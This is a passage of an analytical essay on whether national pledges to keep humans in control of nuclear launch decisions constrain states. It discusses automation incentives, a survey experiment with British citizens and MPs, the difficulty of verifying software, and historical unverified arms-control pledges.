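On either account, the system was meant for use after a nuclear attack had begun, so that the Soviet Union could retaliate even if its leaders had been killed. McGuire adds that Moscow didn't trust its own people to fire. He thinks the United States doesn't need such a system because its military is more professional.

But American presidents have also worried about dying in a decapitation strike before they could order a launch, and they responded by sharing launch authority. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop* that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated it to others in various circumstances. So leaders don't always keep this power to themselves, though these presidents shared it with people, not computers.

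In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin went further, arguing in War on the Rocks, an American defence website, that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI, which they admitted "might seem unfathomable". They wrote that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones were cutting the time available to respond, so an attacker might destroy American NC3 before the president could order retaliation. They added that an enemy who expected to succeed would be harder to deter. Schwartz and Horowitz count very few scholars who advocate automating nuclear use, and the Pentagon promised the opposite three years later. The proposal is therefore poor evidence of what the US government wanted, but it shows that specialists in a country with a large and varied arsenal can make a serious case for automation in public.

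A state that fears decapitation doesn't need a machine to retaliate if it can delegate to officers who would survive and obey. If it has weapons that an enemy can't find, such as missiles on submarines, it doesn't need to retaliate within minutes. Automation helps most when a state's forces are vulnerable and its leaders distrust their officers. North Korea, which has made no human-control pledge, may be in that position. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system, but doesn't specify whether a machine or an officer with standing orders would launch it.

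The claim that no nuclear-armed state wants to automate launch is therefore well supported for the United States, plausible for Britain and France, and doubtful for Russia and North Korea. China, India and Pakistan publish too little about their command systems for outsiders to judge.

### An experiment on automated threats

A state might also automate its launch decisions to make its threats more convincing. Threats of nuclear attack against a nuclear-armed country are hard to believe, because carrying them out would invite devastating retaliation. Schelling compared such confrontations to chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it happen. Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that handing the launch decision to a computer might work the same way, since a computer's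 decision doesn't depend on whether a strike is suicidal unless someone has programmed it to.

They tested this on British respondents with an invented crisis. In 2030 Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is obliged to defend. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, a computer would make it, and Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the threat, and said whether they would support defying it.

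The researchers repeated the experiment with a second sample of citizens, dropping the sentences about who had the final say so that the two versions differed less. They then ran it with members of Parliament. Because there were so few MPs, each read both versions, in random order.

| Sample | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Support for defying the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Lower with automation (20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9%) |
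| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Higher with automation | Lower with automation, but not statistically significant |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% with automation, 38.5% without) | About 9 percentage points lower with automation |

All three samples gave some evidence that automation would help the side making the threat, but the evidence isn't consistent. MPs found the automated threat no more believable but were less willing to defy it. The shift was small, at 0.18 of a point on the original seven-point scale. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when facing a machine that nobody could bargain with. MPs may also have thought that pointing to an unprecedented automated system would make it easier to justify to voters why they backed down. Citizens in the first sample thought an accidental launch over 13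 points more likely with automation, which might discourage a government from building such a system or might frighten its enemies more.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call effects of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest", and they think most leaders are unlikely to take such an extreme step. Respondents in the experiment also read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, but a real government would struggle to prove this. It would be unlikely to publish the source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. Because the benefit comes from being believed, a government could claim to have automated without the danger of doing so.

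The respondents were also the targets of the threat, so their answers are evidence of what Russia might gain from automating, but not of whether Russian leaders would think the gain worth the risk of an accidental war. Still, the results weaken the claim that no state could have a reason to automate. A leader losing a conventional war might want even modestly better odds that NATO would back down.

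A promise to keep humans in control can constrain even a government that already intends to comply, because it makes bluffing harder. A government that would never automate launch decisions may still want its enemies to suspect that it has. By promising human control, it gives up some of that ambiguity, even though its command system does not change. The loss is probably small, because a leader desperate enough to threaten nuclear war could announce in the same speech that the promise no longer applied.

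### When the promise stops being cheap

Intentions can also change after a state has made its promise. McGuire says that in 2021 Pentagon officials couldn't see why anyone would use AI for nuclear decisions. Five years later, he describes the subject as a high-level risk that everyone thinks about daily. Nobody reported an American plan to automate launch in that time, but a possibility that had seemed too odd to discuss became a normal topic of policy.

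Several developments could make automation more attractive. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that if AI speeds up conventional war, a country may fear a defeat so rapid that its leaders die before they can respond. McGuire doubts that navies can keep hiding submarines hundreds of feet long as sensors improve and AI gets better at picking out faint signals, and he wouldn't bet on it even for the next five to ten years. Vaddi thinks navies are not close to losing that ability. If McGuire is right, the states that now feel safest without automation would lose one of their main reasons for feeling safe.

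Machines may also come to outperform people at parts of nuclear decision-making. Jordan Schneider, who hosted the interview, drew a comparison with driving. He already prefers a self-driving taxi to an average human driver, and he expects AI to do better intelligence and targeting work than a sleep-deprived 25-year-old within five or ten years. Vaddi largely accepted this for intelligence and targeting, but not for the decision to use nuclear weapons, which he considers political. A computer might calculate that destroying certain targets would force an enemy to surrender, but fail to account for the enemy population's willingness to fight on. His argument is a good reason for a president to keep the final decision, but not for keeping people at every earlier stage.

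A government can be tempted by nuclear AI even if it misjudges the technology. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, links the risks that countries will take with nuclear AI to both technological progress and their beliefs about it.

Governments therefore have a reason to make promises early, because a state will readily give up automation it sees no use for but will bargain or refuse once it wants it. If the state comes to want automation after promising, the promise can begin to constrain it, as in the earlier model, provided that breaking the promise would harm the state.

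Skeptics can reply that a state will drop its promise as soon as keeping it goes against its interests, and some of the people closest to the pledges have made remarks that support this view. Ford considers what would happen after an all-out nuclear war had begun, when each side would try to destroy the other's remaining weapons before they could be launched. Speed would then matter more than almost anything else, and he sees some logic in fully autonomous nuclear warfighting at that point, much as a warship's crew switches its defensive guns to automatic under missile attack. This would contradict the Biden–Xi statement, but he doubts that leaders would give that much weight in the middle of such a war. McGuire likewise says that "all bets are off" once nuclear weapons start flying, and thinks AI might then make even some decisions to use them, though he holds that humans must make the initial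 decision.

None of the pledges makes an exception for a war in which nuclear weapons have already been used. The American pledges explicitly cover decisions to end nuclear use as well as decisions to start it. If officials who worked on this policy expect human control to lapse after the first exchange, the states that made the pledges have promised more than they are likely to deliver.

The reply is persuasive about wartime but much less persuasive about the years before a war. An automated launch system needs designers, money and testing, so a government would have to commit to it in peacetime, when its survival isn't immediately at stake and a broken promise could still embarrass it. If the pledge stopped the project at that stage, leaders in a later war would have no system to switch on.

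Ford's warship illustrates a gap in this defence. The crew can switch to automatic mode in a moment because that mode is already built in. A nuclear planning system that recommends targets for human approval might need only a small change to proceed without it. A state could build such a system openly as decision support, keep its pledge throughout peacetime, and remove the human step on the first day of a war. As decision support improves, that change will get smaller, and a promise that covers only the launch decision will prevent less.

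Schwartz and Horowitz propose a legally binding agreement among more nuclear powers, which each would also write into its domestic law, so that breaking the promise would have greater consequences. They concede that others might be unable to verify compliance. Such a treaty would strengthen the peacetime restraint, but it would hardly matter more than the Lima statement to a leader whose cities were already under nuclear attack.

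### What reluctance reveals

If governments give up nothing by making the pledges, it seems strange that they have been slow to make them. Vaddi says Washington worked for "a couple of years" to get a statement from China, while Sullivan describes more than a year of negotiation. The two accounts are compatible if Vaddi is counting from the first American efforts after the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Defenders of the pledges can infer that Beijing hesitated because it expected the statement to limit what it could do.

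But Beijing had other reasons to hesitate. Sullivan mentions its general suspicion of American proposals and its reluctance to separate itself from Moscow. McGuire says China is rarely willing to say anything on nuclear policy. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that China has also consistently rejected three-way arms reduction talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. Chinese officials may have feared that even a harmless joint sentence on nuclear weapons would draw them toward those talks.

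The dispute over Taiwan may also have played a part. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to the island, and four months later it agreed to the Lima sentence. A government that treats nuclear diplomacy as a reward for good relations will withhold even a concession that requires no sacrifice. A source quoted by the *South China Morning Post* in November 2026 said that Beijing saw progress on nuclear and strategic questions as a way to stabilize relations with Washington as a whole, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай, Россия и США обсуждают контроль над применением ИИ в ядерных арсеналах*. Later that month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions by advanced AI, a much wider promise than the one in Lima (Faisal (2026), *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must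 Stay in Control of Military AI*). If China had resisted in 2023 and 2024 mainly to protect its military options, it would be odd for it to accept broader language two years later. Improving relations explain the change more easily, although Faisal gives only Bessent's wording of the agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

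Most of these explanations concern the diplomatic drawbacks of making the statement, not the drawbacks of keeping or breaking it. The delay is therefore weak evidence that the pledge constrains China, even weaker than China's earlier refusal to support the broader REAIM Blueprint.

Russia's reluctance is more telling. *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, a Fakti.bg article that draws on the *South China Morning Post*, reported that Moscow was wary of formal limits on AI in nuclear command before the three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, because such limits could restrict its military freedom of action. The main commitments that the Korea Times reported from the leaders' joint declaration included no such limit. The account of Moscow's motives comes from press reports, not a Russian official, and Russia may have been holding out for concessions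 elsewhere. But its reported objection was that a limit could restrict what its military can do, and Russia's is the only government known to have built something like Perimeter.

Russia's statement to the NPT review conference fits this reading. It gives human judgement a "decisive role", which leaves room for a system in which sensors and software decide when a bunker officer receives the authority to launch. If Russia still has such a system, a stricter promise might force it to change or abandon it. Russia would then want some of what the stricter pledges forbid, and would have avoided constraint by choosing looser words. Almost any government can make a pledge of some kind, but screening may still work here through the wording each government will accept.

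## Whether a pledge that cannot be checked can hold

Probably the most common objection to the pledges is that other governments can't see whether a state has handed part of its launch process to a machine, so they can't punish a breach, and a promise doesn't bind a state that faces no punishment for breaking it. In the earlier model, *c* is zero if a breach has no chance of exposure, however large the penalty.

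The second step understates the problem, because governments also tolerate breaches they can see. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute that has long been skeptical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on opponents' violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. It adds that the United States keeps observing agreements long after the other side has stopped. If so, inspectors alone wouldn't make human-control pledges binding, and the objection would also apply to many treaties that have inspectors.

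The third step is too strong. In the stag-hunt case, a pledge works without any penalty because it reassures a rival, who then has less reason to automate. But the rival has to believe the pledge, and the same secrecy that would hide a breach makes it hard for a government to prove that it has kept its promise.

### Why software is hard to inspect

For most of the history of nuclear arms control, governments could check the weapons they were limiting by satellite, photographing submarines under construction, missile silos and test launches. Satellites can't see AI work because it happens indoors, as the Stanford researcher Herbert Lin (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. He doesn't think inspectors inside the building would help much, because they can't tell what a computer is doing unless they view the code it is actually running, and a determined government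 could easily disguise what that code is for.

Suppose a launch-planning program has a setting that makes it wait for an officer's approval. Inspectors find the setting switched on when they visit on Monday, but on Tuesday a technician switches it off, which takes a minute and leaves nothing for a satellite to photograph. The inspectors could have recorded a cryptographic hash of the program, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the code. A matching hash on their next visit would show that the approved program was still on that computer, but not that the computer was still the one connected to the missiles.

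Machine learning makes a pledge even harder to check. A specialist can in principle follow an ordinary program's instructions from input to output. But a trained model contains a vast number of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training, and Lin notes that people generally can't translate these into rules they understand. An inspector with a full copy of a warning model could test it on a thousand simulated attacks and still not know how it would rate the next one.

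Few governments would hand over such a copy anyway, because an enemy could use it to search for an attack that the model would classify as harmless, or for false signals that it would misclassify as an attack. On ChinaTalk, Pranay Vaddi said that making the pledges real would require understanding how each country is integrating AI into its military, which he called "a well-kept secret".

Lin concludes that any international agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". But he mainly discusses promises not to deploy AI that could help a state carry out a successful first strike. A promise that people will authorize every launch is narrower and concerns officers, keys and procedures as well as code.

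### Transparency against security

States often turn down inspections that would let them make an agreement both sides want. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model in which state B can arm in secret and state A tries to watch B. B will cheat unless A has a good enough chance of catching it. But if watching gives A too large a military advantage, A will prefer to attack or build up its own forces. Inspectors who search a base for banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it.

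The first requirement can be written as an inequality. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within a given period, and *t* the chance that A detects an attempt. Let *k* be what the attempt costs B, *G* the gain to B from succeeding rather than being caught and punished, and *S* the total benefit of the agreement, which is the most that A can offer B for complying. If future gains count as much as present ones, B complies when

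(*p* + *t*(1 − *p*)) × *S* ≥ *p* × *G* − *k*

The left side is the reward B stands to lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. B loses the reward if A detects the attempt, or if B succeeds and is visibly armed. The right side is the temptation to cheat. With invented values of 10 for *S*, 30 for *G* and 1 for *k*, deterring an attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success per period requires a detection rate of only 11 per cent. If the chance of success is 30 per cent, the required rate is 71 per cent. Others must therefore watch a state more closely if it can cheat faster, and few military changes are faster than editing installed software.

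NC3 software has nearly all the features Coe and Vaynman expect to make the conflict between transparency and security severe, though they don't discuss nuclear command. It is small, a state can deploy it quickly at many sites, it looks much like permitted software, and it sits among other military secrets. They expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons of similar importance. They also compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, with a ban on making weapons from it. The production ban needs inspectors at a few large, slow plants. The weapons ban might need them at many military bases, searching for a small, quick activity that a state could pass off as conventional explosives testing. A ban on automated launch would be more like the weapons ban.

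States have mostly limited weapons they could count without entering each other's territory. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed on limits for large warships, which spies could monitor, but not for armies or air forces. Most Cold War agreements also relied on each side's own surveillance, although the superpowers accepted inspections in the rare cases where they thought inspectors would learn little else.

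Iraq shows how easily others can misread a refusal to allow inspections. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies knew that Iraq was good at hiding things, so the lack of evidence didn't reassure them. A state that refused to open its nuclear command system would reveal almost nothing about whether it had automated a launch, because a state with humans at every step would refuse too.

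The model also implies that the two sides could reach an agreement, however strong the temptation, if inspections revealed only whether B was cheating. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes something similar for warheads, a protocol through which states could exchange and verify data while keeping it secret. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that with substantial preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI treaties would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control has already overcome. Baker's argument mainly concerns AI development that relies on thousands of specialized chips, which inspectors could look for, but a program that forwards a launch order could run on one ordinary computer.

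Coe and Vaynman set aside the case of a state that wouldn't arm even without an agreement, because it doesn't need one. Skeptics of the human-control pledges think nearly every nuclear-armed state likewise wouldn't automate launch even without a pledge. If they are right, the lack of inspections hardly matters. They can still argue that a pledge has no effect on a state that isn't tempted to automate and can't stop one that is, but the second part of that argument assumes that a breach would stay hidden.

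### What outsiders could check

No government has publicly agreed to a procedure for checking a human-control pledge. Most proposals come from outside government, though the US State Department sponsored the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023). That report proposes confidence-building measures, which are steps that rivals take to reduce mistrust.

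In November 2026, the Russian news site Pravda.Ru described a proposal to physically separate launch systems from networks that run analytical AI, but did not name anyone who had proposed it. Intelligence data would reach command centres only through data diodes and human operators. A data diode lets data travel in only one direction, for example through an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Launch would require mechanical authentication with two keys.

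Inspectors could check a data diode without reading any code, so this measure would expose fewer secrets than most. They would still learn where some of the cables run, which would interest an enemy planning to cut leaders off from their forces. They also couldn't rule out a second cable or a hidden radio link. And a diode doesn't stop false information travelling in the permitted direction. If warning software wrongly rates the probability of an attack at 97 per cent, the diode will pass that rating to the command centre.

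Crew requirements would be easier to observe. Two officers in an underground post have to turn their keys together to launch American Minuteman missiles, and normally a second post must do the same. A state could promise to keep such crews, publish their numbers and let foreign officers watch a shift. Crews need training, housing and transport, so a state would find it harder to hide their removal than to hide a change in code. But the crews' presence wouldn't show whether they check a computer's output or approve it automatically.

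States could also demonstrate their launch procedures to each other. Some American tests of these procedures are already public knowledge. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) mentions annual launches using the airborne launch control system, which lets a crew in an aircraft fire land-based missiles, and simulated Minuteman launches twice a year. Russian or Chinese officers invited to such a test could watch Americans receive an order, authenticate it and carry it out. They wouldn't see the classified performance data, and they couldn't rule out a second, automatic procedure that their hosts hadn't shown them.

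These checks all focus on the final stage, but the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) describes nuclear use as the end of a complex process involving many interdependent systems. Visitors who watch a launch crew don't see the software that assessed the warning or drew up the president's options. The checks are therefore better suited to the narrow Lima wording than to the 2022 pledge, which is broader and harder to verify.

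Another approach would start by checking the software. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) describes an agreement on sharing model weights (the model's parameters), code, training data and logs, with privacy protections so that no country has to reveal everything. Logs could be especially useful for checking human control, because they might show that an officer approved each warning within two seconds. But the state that keeps the logs could forge them.

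An article in War on the Rocks proposes that states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch. This limit would cover errors that a human in the loop fails to catch, which most of the pledges ignore. But a state could not realistically prove compliance from experience. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below 1 in 10,000 per year, it would need about 30,000 years of operation without an accident. It would have to rely instead on calculations about its own systems, which rivals would have to trust.

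### Why the state automates

Whether outsiders can see a breach also depends on the motive behind it. A government that has promised human control might automate its nuclear retaliation to frighten an enemy. This works only if the enemy knows about the system, so the government would have to announce it. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* satirizes the failure to do so. In the film, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but hasn't yet told anyone. By announcing its system, the government would publicly admit breaking its pledge. Other states would learn of the breach without inspectors, and the first step of the skeptics' argument would fail.

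Now suppose the government automates because it wants to respond faster, or because it doubts that its officers would obey an order to launch. The system serves either purpose even if it is kept secret. Disclosure would only harm the government, because enemies would look for ways to fool or disable the system, allies would object, and everyone would know about the broken pledge. In this case the skeptics' argument holds unless someone leaks the secret or foreign intelligence discovers it.

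The government could also repeat its pledge officially while retired generals hinted in interviews that the missiles would launch by themselves. Its enemies might then become more cautious, and it could still deny having broken its word. Other states would have trouble punishing it because the hints might be a bluff.

Perimeter, the closest real case, was mostly secret. The Soviet government put the system into service in the 1980s without announcing it, and Bruce Blair, a nuclear analyst and former American launch officer, brought it to wide public attention in the United States in 1993. Moscow may have had a motive besides the distrust of its own people that McGuire describes. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system, later explained that leaders who knew retaliation was assured could wait instead of launching on an uncertain warning. Neither purpose required telling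 the United States. But in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on duty, so a system built in secret can later become a public warning.

One case is thin evidence, but it suggests that a state could well automate control of its nuclear weapons for reasons that don't require announcing it. A state that only wants to frighten an enemy can claim to have automated when it hasn't. States may therefore announce real breaches less often than the logic of deterrence implies, and some of the breaches they announce would be false.

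### Five earlier pledges

In *Why Arms Control?*, Wolfsthal (2020) credits negotiated, legally binding and verified agreements with reducing nuclear risks and setting rules for competition during and after the Cold War. States have also made important weapons promises without verification, and those are a closer comparison for the human-control pledges.

#### No first use, 1982

In June 1982 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev promised that his country would not use nuclear weapons first. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko read the pledge to the UN General Assembly. Western governments could watch Soviet forces and exercises, but a missile meant for a first strike looks the same as one meant for retaliation, and NATO gave the promise little credit.

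When Germany reunified in 1990, the West German government obtained East German military records. They described exercises in which the Warsaw Pact practised using nuclear weapons early, including some held after the Soviet Union pledged in 1982 not to use them first. This is strong evidence that the pledge hadn't removed first use from military planning, but it doesn't prove that Moscow intended to break its promise. Armies rehearse many operations they hope to avoid, and in some scenarios NATO was about to launch its own nuclear attack. Since the 1970s, Soviet planners had also been paying more attention to winning with conventional forces, which they had in large numbers. The pledge fitted that aim and embarrassed NATO, which refused to rule out first use.

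The superpowers never fought the war that would have tested the Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Russia dropped the pledge in its new military doctrine in November 1993, when its conventional forces had become much weaker, and suffered no serious penalty. The pledge had lasted about as long as it suited Moscow's military position. But Russia withdrew it openly instead of breaking it in secret, so other governments knew it no longer applied.

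#### Detargeting, 1994

In January 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other's countries by the end of May. The United States gave some of its missiles targets in the open ocean and removed the target data from others. Neither government could inspect the other's missile computers, and the accord provided no way to check compliance.

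Both governments said they had complied, and no public evidence shows that either was lying. Neither had much reason to lie, since each could restore its wartime targets within seconds or minutes. Blair argued that a Russian missile fired by accident might even return to its wartime target automatically. The pledge let Clinton tell American audiences that no Russian missiles were pointed at their children, but both countries could fight a nuclear war almost exactly as before.

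The accord did bring one safety benefit that didn't depend on the other side. An American missile launched by accident would be far less likely to start a war if it were aimed at the ocean. Human control of nuclear launch similarly protects a state from errors by its own machines, whatever its rivals do. But a state could remove a human approval step about as quickly as it could change a missile's target.

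#### Tactical weapons, 1991–92

Tactical nuclear weapons are short-range weapons meant for use on or near a battlefield. In September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched tactical weapons from abroad and destroy them. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev responded eight days later with similar Soviet measures, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. These pledges did not require a treaty or inspections.

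Foreign governments could see some of the results because the weapons were leaving bases in allied countries and former Soviet republics, where local officials and soldiers would notice. But foreign governments couldn't count what remained in Russian storage sites or confirm that Russia had dismantled the warheads. The United States finished its withdrawals by mid-1992 and destroyed the ground-launched warheads over roughly the next decade. The last tactical warheads in the other former Soviet republics had reached Russia by May 1992. In 2004, the State Department complained that Russia hadn't kept all its promises about its ground forces' weapons. Russia rejected the charge, and nobody could settle the dispute without inspections.

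These pledges achieved a great deal because both governments wanted the result. Bush feared that a collapsing Soviet Union would lose control of its warheads, and German reunification had left many short-range American weapons without a useful target. The timing also fits Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), which argues, according to the New Books Network's summary, that uncertainty from domestic political change can make arms control possible. When Russia's interests changed, its restraint weakened. In 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, reversing part of the withdrawal that ended in 1992.

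#### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the most binding of these promises and the one that failed worst. The treaty, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Members can complain to the UN Security Council, but the treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union took formal responsibility for the treaty, along with Britain and the United States, and at about the same time was expanding a secret weapons programme under Biopreparat, an organization that also did genuine pharmaceutical work.

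In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly accused it of violating the Biological Weapons Convention in 1980, but could neither prove the charge nor impose a meaningful penalty. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Britain and the United States mostly pressed Gorbachev in private, in part to avoid damaging him or their other negotiations. This supports the National Institute for Public Policy's complaint that governments protect the process at the expense of enforcement. Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

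The programme survived because the Soviet military wanted it and could hide it among legitimate research. Many of the people involved also said they had assumed the United States was secretly continuing its own programme, which President Richard Nixon had ended in 1969. Because the treaty had no inspections, the Americans had no good way to prove they were complying.

Biopreparat also gives a very rough idea of how long a closed state can keep such a secret. If it employed an average of 20,000 people for 15 years, it accumulated 300,000 person-years before its first senior insider defected. At that rate, a launch-automation project with 2,000 insiders would have about a 6 per cent chance of a similar defection in ten years. The real chance might be higher, because many Biopreparat employees didn't know the purpose of their work and so had less to reveal. The secret would probably also come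 out sooner in a country with a free press and an inquisitive legislature. Still, whistleblowers could take many years to expose a breach.

#### Anti-satellite tests, 2022

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile and created more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The following April, Vice President Kamala Harris promised that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of such missiles. If the United States broke that promise, radars in several countries would detect the debris within hours or days, and the debris could remain in orbit for years. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, states can monitor this kind of limit without inspections, because no one would need access to an American base or computer.

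The pledge does not restrict hidden capabilities. It still allows the United States to own and improve missiles that can hit satellites, and to fire them without destroying anything in orbit. The United States gave up little by making the pledge, because it had last hit a satellite with a missile in 2008 and depends heavily on satellites that debris could damage. A pledge is easier to enforce when a breach would be visible, but that visibility doesn't prove that the pledge is changing anyone's behavior.

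### Which features matter

| Pledge | Could others see a breach? | Did the state still want what it had promised to give up? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet no first use, 1982 | Only once it had used the weapons | Probably as an option in war | Never tested in war; Russia withdrew it in 1993 |
| Detargeting, 1994 | No | Not in peacetime | Apparently kept, with little military effect |
| Tactical withdrawals, 1991–92 | In part | Mostly not, at the time | Large withdrawals; Russian compliance disputed |
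| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Rarely | Yes, in the Soviet case | The Soviet Union broke it in secret from the start |
| US anti-satellite test pledge, 2022 | Yes | Little | No known breach |

The states' own interests explain these outcomes better than visibility does. Governments largely kept the detargeting and tactical-weapons pledges, even though rivals could check little or nothing, because they had little reason to break them. The Soviet Union broke the biological weapons treaty because it wanted the weapons and could hide them. In none of the five cases was a government strongly tempted to commit a breach that everyone could see, so it is unclear whether visibility would have restrained one that badly wanted to cheat. The cases are also few and differ in many other ways.

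A human-control pledge is most like detargeting in its effect on military readiness, because outsiders can't see compliance and a state could reverse it in minutes. It also shares two weaknesses with the Biological Weapons Convention. Decision-support software can provide cover for automated launch, much as pharmaceutical work did for Biopreparat, and a state that can't check its rivals may assume they are cheating. But leaders have a much stronger reason to keep a human-control pledge, because an automated launch system could mistakenly start a war that destroys their own state, while a secret biological weapons programme carried little risk of starting one.

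That reason may be enough while warning times are long and leaders trust their officers. If either changes, the anti-satellite pledge suggests that states could strengthen a human-control pledge by adding a promise about something outsiders can observe. For example, a state could promise to keep two officers at every launch post and to notify its rivals before changing that rule. It could still secretly break the human-control pledge in its software, but outsiders would be more likely to notice if it sent the crews home.

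## Whether the pledges have become a norm

A state that could secretly break its pledge may still keep it because its officials think letting a machine start a nuclear war would be wrong, or because they know everyone else thinks so. Defenders of the pledges mean roughly this when they say repeated statements build a norm.

A norm differs from a common habit in how people react when someone breaks it. In a rainy city most people carry umbrellas, but nobody minds if someone goes without. Most people also queue for the bus, and anyone who walks to the front hears complaints and usually offers an excuse. Counting how many people follow each custom would not reveal this difference.

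Human control over nuclear launch could be either kind of custom. American presidents kept the launch decision in human hands for decades before anyone promised to, and they may have done so to protect themselves. No government has openly abandoned human control, so nobody has seen how the others would react. The available evidence is indirect and consists of how the pledge has spread and what governments did when others asked them to accept it as a duty.

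### How a standard takes hold

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. They describe three stages in how a norm develops. First, committed people or organizations, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments to adopt the standard. If enough governments do, the norm reaches a tipping point and a "cascade" follows, in which others join largely to be seen as respectable members of the group. In the last stage, officials take the standard for granted and stop arguing about it.

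Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted it. It also needs the support of the states without which its purpose would fail. In their example, about 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines in May 1997, and roughly twice as many signed the treaty that December. The United States didn't sign, but it kept explaining why it needed mines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink treat such explanations as evidence of a norm, because a government wouldn't bother to explain conduct it thought needed no justification.

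A norm can also constrain governments that don't believe in it. Frank Schimmelfennig showed how in *The Community Trap* (2001), a study of the European Union's expansion into eastern Europe. Several member states expected poorer newcomers to take some of their subsidies and compete with their farms and factories. But they had said for decades that European integration was open to all the continent's democracies, and supporters of expansion quoted those statements back to them. The reluctant governments couldn't refuse without looking insincere, and in 1998 the Union opened accession talks.

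Schimmelfennig's mechanism, often called rhetorical entrapment, resembles an audience cost, except that the speaker loses standing in an argument but may not lose votes. It depends on someone quoting the old promise in front of people whose opinion the speaker values. EU governments met constantly and thought of themselves as a community, while nuclear rivals meet much less often and have a much weaker sense of community.

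### The nuclear taboo as a test case

The best-studied norm about nuclear weapons is the one against using them, which no state has done in war since August 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), Nina Tannenwald asked whether fear of retaliation could explain this, and compared American decisions in 1945, the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea, North Vietnam and Iraq had no nuclear weapons, although in Korea and Vietnam American leaders also had to think about the Soviet Union and China. Tannenwald found that American officials increasingly treated nuclear use as something a civilized country doesn't do, and that by 1991 they hardly considered it.

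Her most useful evidence comes from people who resented the taboo. In March 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed in a meeting of the National Security Council that the "tabu" surrounding atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. They would have had no reason to complain about it if they had no wish to use the weapons. In the earlier model's terms, this suggests that *b* and *c* were both sometimes above zero for their government.

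T. V. Paul, another political scientist, accepts that something restrains leaders but prefers to call it a tradition. In his account, concern for their country's reputation and the precedent they would set restrains them more than moral revulsion does. The difference matters because a leader who follows a tradition out of self-interest may drop it when those interests change.

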